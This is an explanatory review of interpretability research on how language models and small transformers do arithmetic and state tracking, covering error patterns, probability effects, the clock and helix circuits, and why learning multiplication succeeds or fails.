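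Repeated attempts at the same problem help show whether a model solves it rarely or never. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the small reasoning model R1-7B solved no four-digit multiplications in base 7 with one attempt at each, but 26% with 32 attempts. Every problem could have had about a 1% chance of success per attempt, or the model could have been able to solve about a quarter of the problems sometimes and the rest never. The results for eight-digit multiplication help separate these cases. For some models and number bases, the share of unsolved problems kept falling with more attempts, while for others it stopped falling after 8 to 16, so further retries did little for the problems that remained.

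Asking a model the same question again doesn't help if it always picks its most probable token, because it gives the same answer each time. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which, even in this setting, small changes to the numbers turned right answers into wrong ones. The chance of an error here means the share of problems the model gets wrong, since nothing within a run is random.

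### What the wrong answers look like

Two strategies with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Random slips, for example, would not lead two models to the same wrong answer of 185 kiwis.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes Wen and colleagues' finding that wrong digits in ten-digit addition tend to be off by one. Wen and colleagues propose that the model uses the columns to the right to estimate each carry as a decimal, then rounds down. In 445 + 555, the estimate for the hundreds column should be 9/10 + 10/100 = 1.0. If noise lowers it to 0.98, the model drops the carry and answers 900 instead of 1,000. In 465 + 575, the estimate should be 1.4, so the same noise doesn't change the answer. Errors did cluster where this value was close to a whole number. Unlike a constant error rate, this account predicts which sums will fail and what the wrong answers will be.

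Bolton and colleagues tested whether the same account works for multiplication, using 16,991 problems and five small models that answered without writing out steps. For two-digit products, the account predicted Qwen3.5-2B's errors less well than a flat line did. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one in 92.7% of cases. Guessing would give 44.4%, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity.

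One possible reason is that knowing whether the tens digit is odd takes less information than knowing the digit itself. Whether it is odd depends only on each number's last digit and whether each number's own tens digit is odd, which leaves 400 combinations to learn. The exact digit depends on the last two digits of both numbers, giving 10,000 combinations. Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the model, so this is a guess about its strategy.

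The smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B was slightly more accurate overall (61% compared with 56%), but its wrong tens digits matched only 69.5% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B showed no such pattern, though they got fewer than a third of the products right. Judging by accuracy alone, the two Qwen models would have seemed to work in much the same way.

The same pattern of errors can fit more than one strategy. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites work that found errors concentrated in the middle digits of products and attributed them to pattern matching. But a model that used long multiplication and made random mistakes would also make most of them in the middle, where there are more digits to multiply and add. For two three-digit numbers, the five columns contain one, two, three, two and one products of digits. The survey also cites a finding that models can get the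 first digit right but fail to determine the last. This is harder to reconcile with long multiplication, which gets the last digit from a single product.

### Errors that follow probability

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation that doesn't depend on task size. Language models learn by predicting text, so they should do better when the task, the input and especially the correct answer are common in text, even if uncommon cases take no more work.

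"Embers of Autoregression" tested whether GPT-4's accuracy depends on how common a task is and how probable the answer is. One task used ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places. A shift of 13 is common on the internet because people use it to hide spoilers, while a shift of two is rare. GPT-4 was much better at decoding the common one. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. It also reversed lists of words correctly in 97% of cases when the result was a probable sentence, compared with 53% when it wasn't. Its errors could be quite fluent, as when it decoded a message that should have read "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

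McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the input, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. Only one answer to a cipher fits, but the second factor still matters because the model has learned the cipher imperfectly. If the model's estimate of fit is 20 times higher for the right sentence than for a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times more common, the model should give the wrong one five times the probability.

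Training for reasoning reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1-preview's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model did about equally well on common and rare tasks until the researchers made them harder. For example, when all the words began with the same letter, it sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

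Accuracy may also fall with size because longer problems appear less often in text. Any particular eight-digit product, for example, is far rarer than 12 × 12.

### Separating probability from strategy

To separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the output's probability, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed. The cipher experiment varies only the probability, because a probable and an improbable message of the same length need the same number of shifts. A model that treated every letter alike and made errors at random would be equally accurate on both.

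*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models with questions about plausible and implausible sentences at several levels of complexity. On questions of medium difficulty, Claude without reasoning fell from 96% to 74% on plausible sentences between the first and second levels, and from 95% to 76% on implausible ones. The added complexity lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while plausibility made little difference. At the sixth level, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on easy questions by 49 points for implausible sentences but only 14 for plausible ones. Plausibility had probably been helping the model where it couldn't work out the structure, as Bayes' rule would predict. However, reasoning helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on plausible sentences.

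Models can even do worse on an easier task when it resembles a familiar one. Malek and colleagues edited 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. The accuracy of o1 fell from 87% on the originals to 60% on the easy versions, and the accuracy of the newer o3 fell from 88% to 74%. The models often repeated reasoning from the original puzzle. The researchers also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a different story but the same logic. Every model did better on the rewritten set, with o1 rising from 50% to 59%.

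Wrong answers can also help distinguish between the explanations, because they should tend towards more common outputs if probability is responsible. The odd-or-even pattern in Qwen3.5-2B doesn't fit this. Bolton and colleagues calculated that the model's general preference for certain digits would produce the pattern about 44% of the time, the same as guessing.

The two accounts can also both be true. McCoy and colleagues analyse the problem that training sets a model and make no claim about how the model solves it. Frequent exposure to 13-letter shifts could have taught a model a table of letter pairs for that shift alone. Probability would then explain why the model learned the table, and the table would explain its errors on other shifts. Alternatively, the model might decode the right letters for any shift but output a more common word instead. That would be a readout failure, and a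 probe might still find the right letters inside the model. If the model had only a table for 13, the right letters for a shift of two would never appear inside it, although its accuracy could be the same in both cases.

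## Small models trained on one task: why some learn a general method and others do not

When tests of a model's outputs can't show which of several internal strategies it uses, researchers have to look inside it. This is easiest when the model has only a few layers and is trained on a single task, because they can then trace most of the computation from input to answer. They can also train two models that differ in one respect, such as how the digits are written, and compare the one that succeeds with the one that fails.

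### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all the training pairs right but few of the others, so it had memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

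By then, the model was turning numbers into angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full turn. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine the sines and cosines of the two angles into the sine and cosine of their sum. Each possible answer c then gets a score that adds up one term for each frequency the model uses:

score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the maximum score at every frequency. A single circle with k = 1 would barely separate the correct answer from its neighbours, because an answer off by one would score 0.998 instead of 1. This model used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

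Removing these five frequencies reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Nanda and colleagues also found that the circular method grew gradually during training, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when training, which penalised large weights, removed the memorised answers.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a second method, found in similar networks trained on a dial with 59 numbers. The paper calls the addition of angles the Clock. In the second method, the Pizza, the network finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers and gets the answer from the midpoint's direction from the centre. This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, because their midpoint is the centre itself and so has no direction. On a 12-hour dial, for example, the pairs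 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 have different sums but the same midpoint.

The Pizza network makes up for this by arranging the numbers in different orders on several circles, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. It got every sum right when it used all its circles, but its accuracy fell to 32.8% when it used only one, and to zero for pairs a certain distance apart. The accuracy of a Clock network limited to one circle did not depend on distance in this way. Two networks with perfect scores can therefore have different weak points that ordinary tests don't reveal.

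More recent work disputes the division into two methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined networks that Zhong and colleagues published and found that the first MLP layer of the Clock network also receives the sum of the two points, as the Pizza network's does. They conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both methods as versions of a single procedure. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that all the sets share. In the exact version of this idea, the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10.

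Whether two networks use the same strategy thus depends on how detailed the description is. The details matter for predicting errors, and the studies still disagree about them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the Clock network's responses do depend on the distance between the two numbers.

### Two ways of tracking reordered objects

The cup game can show what happens when a task gets longer, unlike modular addition, which has only 3,481 possible pairs on a dial with 59 numbers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) tested whether trained models use the tree of paired swaps. They trained small open language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on 900,000 sequences, each with 100 reorderings of three or five objects. The models had to give the arrangement after every reordering, without writing intermediate steps.

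Some of the models behaved as though they used the tree. Others first worked out the parity of the arrangement, meaning whether an odd or an even number of swaps produces it, and then used a tree-like procedure to choose among the arrangements with that parity. The earlier example had eight cup swaps, an even number, so a model can rule out 60 of the 120 possible arrangements just by counting the swaps.

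Li and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to tell the strategies apart:

- **Patching.** They changed the first reordering in a sequence, then restored the original internal values at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to a chosen position. In a tree, information about the first reordering moves along the sequence in jumps that double with each round. To bring back the original answer, the researchers therefore had to restore much longer stretches in deeper layers. In parity-first models, there was also a range in which the patch brought back part of the original answer but left its parity wrong.
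- **Probes.** In parity-first models, a probe could read the parity in early layers, well before it could read the full arrangement. In tree models, it could read the parity only at the final layer or not at all.
- **Attention.** Parity-first models had early attention heads that looked mostly at reorderings with odd parity. One such head favoured them at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with about 3% for the highest-scoring head in a tree model.

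Patching and probing agreed on which group each model belonged to. Neither method showed a model tracking the objects one reordering at a time or using the fixed-depth shortcut that exists for three objects. Li and colleagues caution that these signs are necessary but not sufficient, so a model that shows all of them could still differ from the idealised procedure.

Both groups were perfect up to roughly the length of their training sequences, and then accuracy dropped steeply. The tree models generally stayed accurate at greater lengths than the parity-first models. The parity-first models kept getting the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the arrangement wrong. For example, if the correct answer was 25341, which is even, such a model might answer 12345, which is also even, but not 52341, which is odd. The tree models began to get parity and arrangement wrong at the same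 length.

This is close to a controlled test of whether a model's internal strategy explains its failure on larger tasks. Models that were equally accurate at familiar lengths computed their answers differently, and the method they used correlated with how long a sequence they could handle and what kinds of errors they made. In one experiment, five GPT-2 models trained on sequences of 25 reorderings all had perfect accuracy at that length. The two that had learned the tree method could also handle sequences of 50 without further training, but the three that had learned the parity-first method could not.

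That experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. To save time, Li and colleagues classified the models in their later experiments by how accuracy on parity and on arrangements fell with length, instead of by patching and probing. The classification was therefore not independent of the result. The main comparison avoids this problem because its two groups also differed in their internal values.

A lack of rounds can't explain why the tree models' accuracy drops just after 100 reorderings, because the seven rounds needed for 100 would also cover 128. The tree method apparently worked only on sequences like those in training, as did the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues trained.

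Which strategy a model learned depended partly on chance, and changing the order of the training examples could change the result. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two strategies. Pythia models tended to learn the tree if they had been pretrained on ordinary text and the parity-first method if they had not. Model size made little difference. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-first method, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the tree. Apparently, learning an easy partial solution early in training can lead a model to a less robust method, even though the partial solution is correct.

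### The middle digits of a product

Both strategies in the reordering experiments worked at the trained length, but a model trained one way can fail at multiplication even on numbers of the size it was trained on. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared two models on products of two four-digit numbers. Both had the same architecture of two layers with four attention heads each.

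Long multiplication shows what such a model has to compute. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ and b₀ are the last digits of the two factors. For each column k:

column sum: sₖ = sum of all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k

running sum: tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right

digit: cₖ = the last digit of tₖ

carry: rₖ = tₖ divided by 10, rounded down

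For 12 × 34, the calculation goes as follows.

| Column | Products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from the bottom up gives 408. The running sum matters because it determines both the digit and the carry. Because of carries, changing the last digit of a factor can change every digit of the answer, as in 3,333 × 3 = 9,999 and 3,334 × 3 = 10,002. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digits, either directly or through carries, and the seventh depends on all sixteen. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency.

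The standard model trained on 80,800 multiplication problems with their answers, written from the last digit to the first. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. The other model started training on worked solutions. For 12 × 34, the steps would be 48 + 360 and the total so far, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. This model got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps.

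In the successful model, the first layer appears to prepare products before the model uses them in the answer. At each position, an attention head attends mainly to one digit from each factor and stores a combination of the two there. The output does not show these combinations. When the model writes the third digit from the right, heads in the second layer attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs for a₂ × b₀, a₁ × b₁ and a₀ × b₂, along with those that determine the carry.

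The evidence for this storage comes mainly from attention patterns, which don't prove that the answer depends on each stored pair. Other tests support the broader comparison between the two models. When Bai and colleagues replaced one input digit, the successful model's scores changed for the output digits that should depend on it. In the standard model, the scores for the middle output digits didn't change for some of the input digits that should affect them. A probe also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful model.

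The standard model learned the last two digits and the leading digit early and the third from the right later, but it never learned the fourth to seventh. All the remaining error came from these digits, and further training didn't reduce it. A model with 12 layers and eight heads per layer got stuck in the same way. Lack of size can't explain the failure, because a two-layer model can do the whole task once training finds suitable weights. When Bai and colleagues added a training signal that rewarded the small model for tracking the running sum, it reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps.

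### Is the layout to blame?

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in one line and processing them with a transformer, not from multiplication itself. Wei lays out two binary numbers as a grid, where each cell holds the product of one digit from each number. A small network then repeatedly updates every cell, using only that cell and its immediate neighbours. The products move diagonally into a single column, and carries move along that column one cell at a time.

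When 5 × 7 is written in binary as 101 × 111, the column totals from the right are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. The 2 becomes 0 and carries 1 to the next column, raising its total to 2. The same step is repeated in that column and the one after it, giving 100011, which is 35. A network with 321 adjustable parameters learned this carrying rule from numbers of two to six binary digits. It then multiplied correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 digits, or 683 times the length of the longest numbers in training.

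The result shows that a small network can learn a rule that works far beyond its training sizes, but it has three weaknesses as an argument about why transformers fail. The grid already contains every product of digits before the network starts, so the network doesn't have to learn to find and multiply the right pairs, as Bai's successful model did. The training examples also showed each step of the correct rule, so the network never had to discover a procedure from answers alone. Finally, the network makes more updates for longer numbers, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token.

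Wei's own comparison also shows that a better layout isn't enough. Transformers given the same grid and training learned the single steps perfectly but failed when repeating them on grids larger than those in training. Wei treats layout and architecture as inseparable and would not expect the grid to help a transformer. If so, the result does little to contradict Bai's diagnosis of transformers. Wei and Bai disagree partly because they use "long-range" differently. Wei does not count influence that travels step by step through neighbouring cells, although in any layout the last digit of 3,334 affects the first digit of 3,334 × 3.

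In a more direct test, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, kept the numbers in one line and trained six-layer transformers on a million products of numbers with up to four digits, without written steps. The model got 1% of the products right when the digits were next to each other. With a space token between digits, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% right. Accuracy rose even though the spaces put the digits further apart, so distance along the line can't be the whole problem.

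The successful model again learned the middle digits last. At the space before each answer digit, it represented the incoming carry as an angle, much as the modular addition networks did with numbers. Satariyan and colleagues tested this by patching in values from another problem with a nearly identical column sum but a different carry. If a column sums to 47, a carry of 10 should give the digit 7 and a carry of 5 the digit 2. For the fourth digit from the right, the patched model gave the digit that matched the new carry in up to 84% of cases. For the fifth, the same patch had little effect because the model still held that carry at a neighbouring space.

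The remaining errors were concentrated in these two middle digits and were almost always off by one. A carry that is one too high or too low would produce this pattern, but so would a small error in the angle that represents the digit itself. Because the column sums were matched, the patches could not separate the carry from the running sum. Still, unlike Bai's attention patterns, these experiments connect a particular kind of error to a causally tested internal quantity.

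Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces help because they give each carry a position used for nothing else. They did not rule out that the spaces just provide more room for computation, and they trained the model without spaces only once. Older results suggest that a separate position isn't always necessary. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), Shen, Bubeck and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on 300,000 products of numbers with one to five digits. They also put spaces between the digits, but only to make each digit a separate token. They varied whether they padded all the numbers to the same length with zeros and whether the answer began with its last digit.

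| Training | Format | Correct 4 × 4-digit products |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, answers only | Last digit first | about 1% |
| Bai and colleagues, written steps gradually removed | Last digit first | 100% |
| Shen and colleagues, mixed lengths | Plain | 8% |
| Shen and colleagues, mixed lengths | Last digit of answer first | 28% |
| Shen and colleagues, mixed lengths | Zero padding | 73% |
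| Shen and colleagues, mixed lengths | Both changes | 100% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, a million problems | Zero padding, no spaces | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, a million problems | Zero padding, space tokens | 89% |

These results undermine the strong version of both positions. Transformers can learn four-digit multiplication from numbers written in one line, so that layout doesn't make failure inevitable. They can also learn it from answers alone, so the failure of Bai and colleagues' standard model doesn't show a general limit of ordinary training. Bai's format was close to Shen's most successful one, since numbers that all have four digits need no padding. But Shen and colleagues used almost four times as many problems, included many easy ones, and made 300 passes through the data, whereas Bai's standard model had stopped improving after 13 passes.

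The easy problems may be important because, with padding, a product such as 0007 × 0008 uses the same positions as a hard one but has almost no carries, so a model can learn parts of the method before it needs all of them. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) also recommends more easy examples, along with reversed answers and more layers. Bai and colleagues found that adding layers alone made no difference, so extra depth probably helps only when the training examples lead the model to use it. Removing written steps during training could similarly help a model learn the full method. No experiment has yet varied the format, the share of easy problems and the intermediate steps together, so their relative importance is unknown.

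### How far this carries over

Most of these transformers learned methods that are general only within the problem sizes they were trained on. Bai and colleagues and Satariyan and colleagues tested their models on new four-digit problems, not on longer ones. With Shen and colleagues' format, a model multiplied two 12-digit numbers almost perfectly, but it had been trained on numbers of up to 15 digits. When they trained a model to add numbers of up to ten digits with written steps, it wrote only ten steps for longer numbers and left out the remaining digits. If a general method must be right at every size, the best candidate here is Wei's network, which isn't a transformer.

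General-purpose models also learn under very different conditions. They see arithmetic scattered through ordinary text, often with several digits in one token, and their training does not focus on one task. Satariyan and colleagues argue that these conditions explain why their small model computes an explicit carry while large models are reported to use heuristics, since training never forced the large models to handle carries systematically. That is plausible, but they did not test it by changing how a large model is trained. Bai and colleagues mention a model with two billion parameters that levelled off at 95% after arithmetic training, so the 1% result does not hold for every larger model.

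Some findings should transfer more easily than the circuits themselves. Because a two-layer network can multiply four-digit numbers perfectly, a model's failure on such products doesn't by itself mean that it has too few layers. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that transformers learn the digits of a product partly independently of one another. A model that gets few whole products right may therefore have learned the outer digits and lack a method only for the middle ones, as happened in Bai's standard model.

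Claims beyond arithmetic have less support. *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a UChicago News article about Bai's study, describes the same long-range problem as appearing throughout language modelling, but the experiments covered only multiplication. Some of the models Li and colleagues studied were closer to ordinary language models because they had already learned from general text. Those models still needed hundreds of thousands of examples of reordered objects, and it isn't known whether they use the same tree to follow a story. If the order of training examples can change a model's strategy, researchers also can't assume that a circuit found in one model exists in the next version, even when both score the same.

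## Arithmetic in general-purpose language models

General-purpose models learn to add from the arithmetic in ordinary text. Several research groups have traced how such models compute short sums, and they variously describe the process as a collection of rules, a rotation, and two parallel pathways. Most of this work uses sums so small that the model produces the whole answer as a single token. Studies of longer answers, which the model has to write from left to right, are more useful for explaining why accuracy falls as sums grow.

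### A collection of rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or by recalling stored answers. It tests GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, all released between 2021 and 2024, on prompts with a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Its running example is "226 − 68 =", which is four tokens in Llama 3 because each whole number up to 999 has its own token.

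They found the circuit by activation patching, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. For example, they patched one component's output from 21 + 17 = into a run on 226 − 68 = and measured how much probability shifted from 158 to 38. In Llama 3 8B, only a few attention heads had much effect. One head copies the first number to the equals sign, another copies the second number, and a third copies the operator. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then work out the answer at the equals sign, where a probe could read it only from layer 16 onwards.

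To check the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside it with an average. The circuit alone kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score the model gives the right answer relative to the top score. This differs from the share of answers that stay correct, because a circuit could keep most of that score and still score a wrong answer above the right one.

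About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers were enough for the arithmetic. Each neuron responds to a certain pattern in the numbers, and many of them raise the scores of answers that fit the pattern. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others respond when a number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5, or when the result has a 6 in the tens place. Others respond when both numbers are the same, and raise the score of 0 for subtraction.

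No single rule of this kind produces 158, but several together can. A rule for results between 150 and 180 fits 31 numbers. Only 158, 168 and 178 also fit a rule for results ending in 8, and of those only 158 fits a rule for a 5 in the tens place. The neurons add to the scores of the answers that fit their rules without ruling out the rest, and the model answers 158 if that number gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and place it somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation.

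They could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one type of rule. They drew up the list of types by looking through the neurons' response patterns, then used a program to match neurons to rules. A neuron matched a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by at least 60% with the prompts the rule covered. The labels are therefore approximate. For example, a neuron that responds to numbers from 105 to 205 is matched to a rule for 100 to 200.

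Two ablation experiments give stronger evidence that the model uses these neurons. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons belonging to one rule. Accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually fell less on prompts that didn't fit. Some accuracy should remain, because other rules still support the right answer. In the second, they switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a single prompt, and repeated this for each prompt. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The rules therefore help predict which prompts the model will get wrong when a researcher removes particular neurons.

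The rules do much less to explain the errors that the intact model makes. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether too few rules apply to the prompts it gets wrong, or whether the rules that do apply give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, and total support for the right answer was only slightly lower on those prompts.

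They conclude that the errors come mainly from weak support for the correct answer. But a model errs when a wrong answer scores higher than the correct one, so support for the wrong answer matters just as much, and the comparison leaves it out. The analysis also doesn't predict which sums will fail or what the wrong answers will be. The circuit was derived only from correct answers, a common limitation of such studies.

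The experiments also didn't make the task more complicated. The numbers in the prompts ranged from 0 to 300, and no result exceeded 1,000. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 is of little use for eight-digit sums, so it's plausible that a model relying on such rules would fail on them. But eight-digit numbers take up several tokens, and the model may handle them by another method.

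### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a position along a line combined with positions on four circles. Counting once around the circles takes 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, so 7, 17 and 27 all share one position on the circle with period 10. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and the formula for the whole structure is:

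helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The matrix C places these nine quantities in the residual stream. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle, as in the Clock method that Nanda and colleagues found in small models. Adding the angles for 47 and 38 and dropping full turns gives the following result.

| Period of circle | Angle for 47 | Angle for 38 | Angle for the sum | Possible answers |
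|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 turn | 0 | 1/2 turn | odd numbers |
| 5 | 2/5 turn | 3/5 turn | 0 | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 7/10 turn | 8/10 turn | 5/10 turn | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 47/100 turn | 38/100 turn | 85/100 turn | 85 or 185 |

The position along the line can then distinguish 85 from 185.

Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether GPT-J relies on the helix. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the internal state for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 8.34, compared with 7.21 when they inserted only the fitted helix and 3.09 when they inserted a polynomial fit with equally many terms. Deleting the helix from the residual stream did about as much damage as deleting the whole state at that position. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything.

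In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and the layers after that turn it into scores for possible answers. The middle step is the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but they couldn't isolate that computation. They also found that the helix for the sum explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they think this model likely uses modified or additional methods. However, *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, a paper from 2026, describes digit directions with a rotational structure in the Llama 3 family.

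GPT-J often gets two-digit sums wrong, which makes its mistakes useful to study. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were exactly ten too low and 28% were exactly ten too high. An answer that is ten too low, such as 75 for 47 + 38, looks like a dropped carry. Dropped carries would make these answers more common when the last digits sum to ten or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. A model can therefore make an error that looks like a slip in the school method without using that method.

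The circles may be another cause. Suppose the model scores each candidate by adding up cosines, as the small modular addition networks do, and all four circles count equally. The right answer, 85, then scores 4. The answers 75 and 95 both score 3.81, because they differ from 85 only on the circle with period 100, and only by a tenth of a turn. The answers 84 and 86 score 1.12. A little noise would therefore produce errors of ten much more often than errors of one.

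GPT-J's actual scores did rise and fall with a period of ten. They also tended to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why the most common wrong answers are ten too low. But Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for this pattern after seeing the errors, and they didn't check whether removing the pattern would prevent the errors.

### How accurately models represent numbers

Errors could also arise earlier, if the model represents the numbers it has to add imprecisely. This seems to be rare. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found the same kind of wave pattern in models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. A probe designed around such waves read the input numbers with over 90% accuracy in most of the layers they tested. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*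 (2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B deviates from the pattern, and that imprecise number representations explain some of models' arithmetic errors.

Longer numbers are harder to represent at a single token. Štefánik and colleagues used a probe to test how much of a long number could be recovered from the internal state at its last token. In a small Llama model, which splits long numbers into groups of digits, the probe recovered the group just before the last one with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three groups and was close to zero for the fifth group back. This doesn't necessarily cause errors, because attention heads can still retrieve the earlier groups from the positions where those groups appear.

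The researchers also looked for correct answers inside Llama 3.2 3B when its output was wrong. A probe found the right answer in at least one layer for 26% of the wrong multiplications, 57% of the wrong subtractions and 94% of the wrong divisions. These cases could be readout failures. The percentages probably overstate how common such failures are, because the probe needed to succeed at only one layer and a probe trained to give correct results may do part of the calculation itself. The subtraction figure is also based on very few errors, since the model got 99.8% of subtractions right.

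### Two pathways in Claude

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the model from features that each respond to a recognisable property of the text, and traced how these features affect one another. One pathway roughly estimates the answer, at about 92. The other works only on the last digits, and its features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" support answers that end in 5. The rough estimate alone can't separate 92 from 95, and the last digit alone would also allow 85 or 105, but together they give 95.

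When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. The traced pathways contained no such step. This explanation is what a person would typically write, and Claude had many such explanations to learn from. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of its internal strategy. The tracing method is also limited, because it works on an approximation of the model and doesn't explain why attention heads attend to the tokens they do.

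### Do these descriptions conflict?

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) contrasts studies that find heuristics with studies that find more structured mechanisms, and places the work on Claude in the second group. It concludes that a unified account is still missing, but the descriptions have a lot in common. Neurons pass on little when their input is low, so a neuron whose input follows a wave with period 10 and peaks whenever the sum ends in 5 would respond mainly to 5, 15, 25 and so on. Nikankin and colleagues would call this a rule for results ending in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the neuron reads the circle with period 10, and in Claude it would belong to the last-digit pathway. A rule for results between 150 and 180 could likewise be a neuron responding near the peak of a wave with a much longer period.

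In all three accounts, the model works out several partial facts about the answer in parallel and adds up the support for each candidate. All three also imply the same typical mistake, an answer with the right last digit but the wrong tens digit, which occurs when the information about size is too weak. GPT-J's errors of ten therefore fit all three accounts and can't be used to choose between them.

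Some differences between the helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts are substantive. The rules in Llama 3 8B include one for subtraction results that are divisible by 8, and no circle with period 2, 5, 10 or 100 can pick out those numbers. This may be related to the helix's poorer fit in Llama 3.1. The accounts also differ on whether the model computes an intermediate result. In GPT-J, the middle layers seem to assemble a representation of the whole sum before later layers read it. A bag of heuristics doesn't need such a stage, because many of its neurons map a pattern in the two numbers directly to a set of answers.

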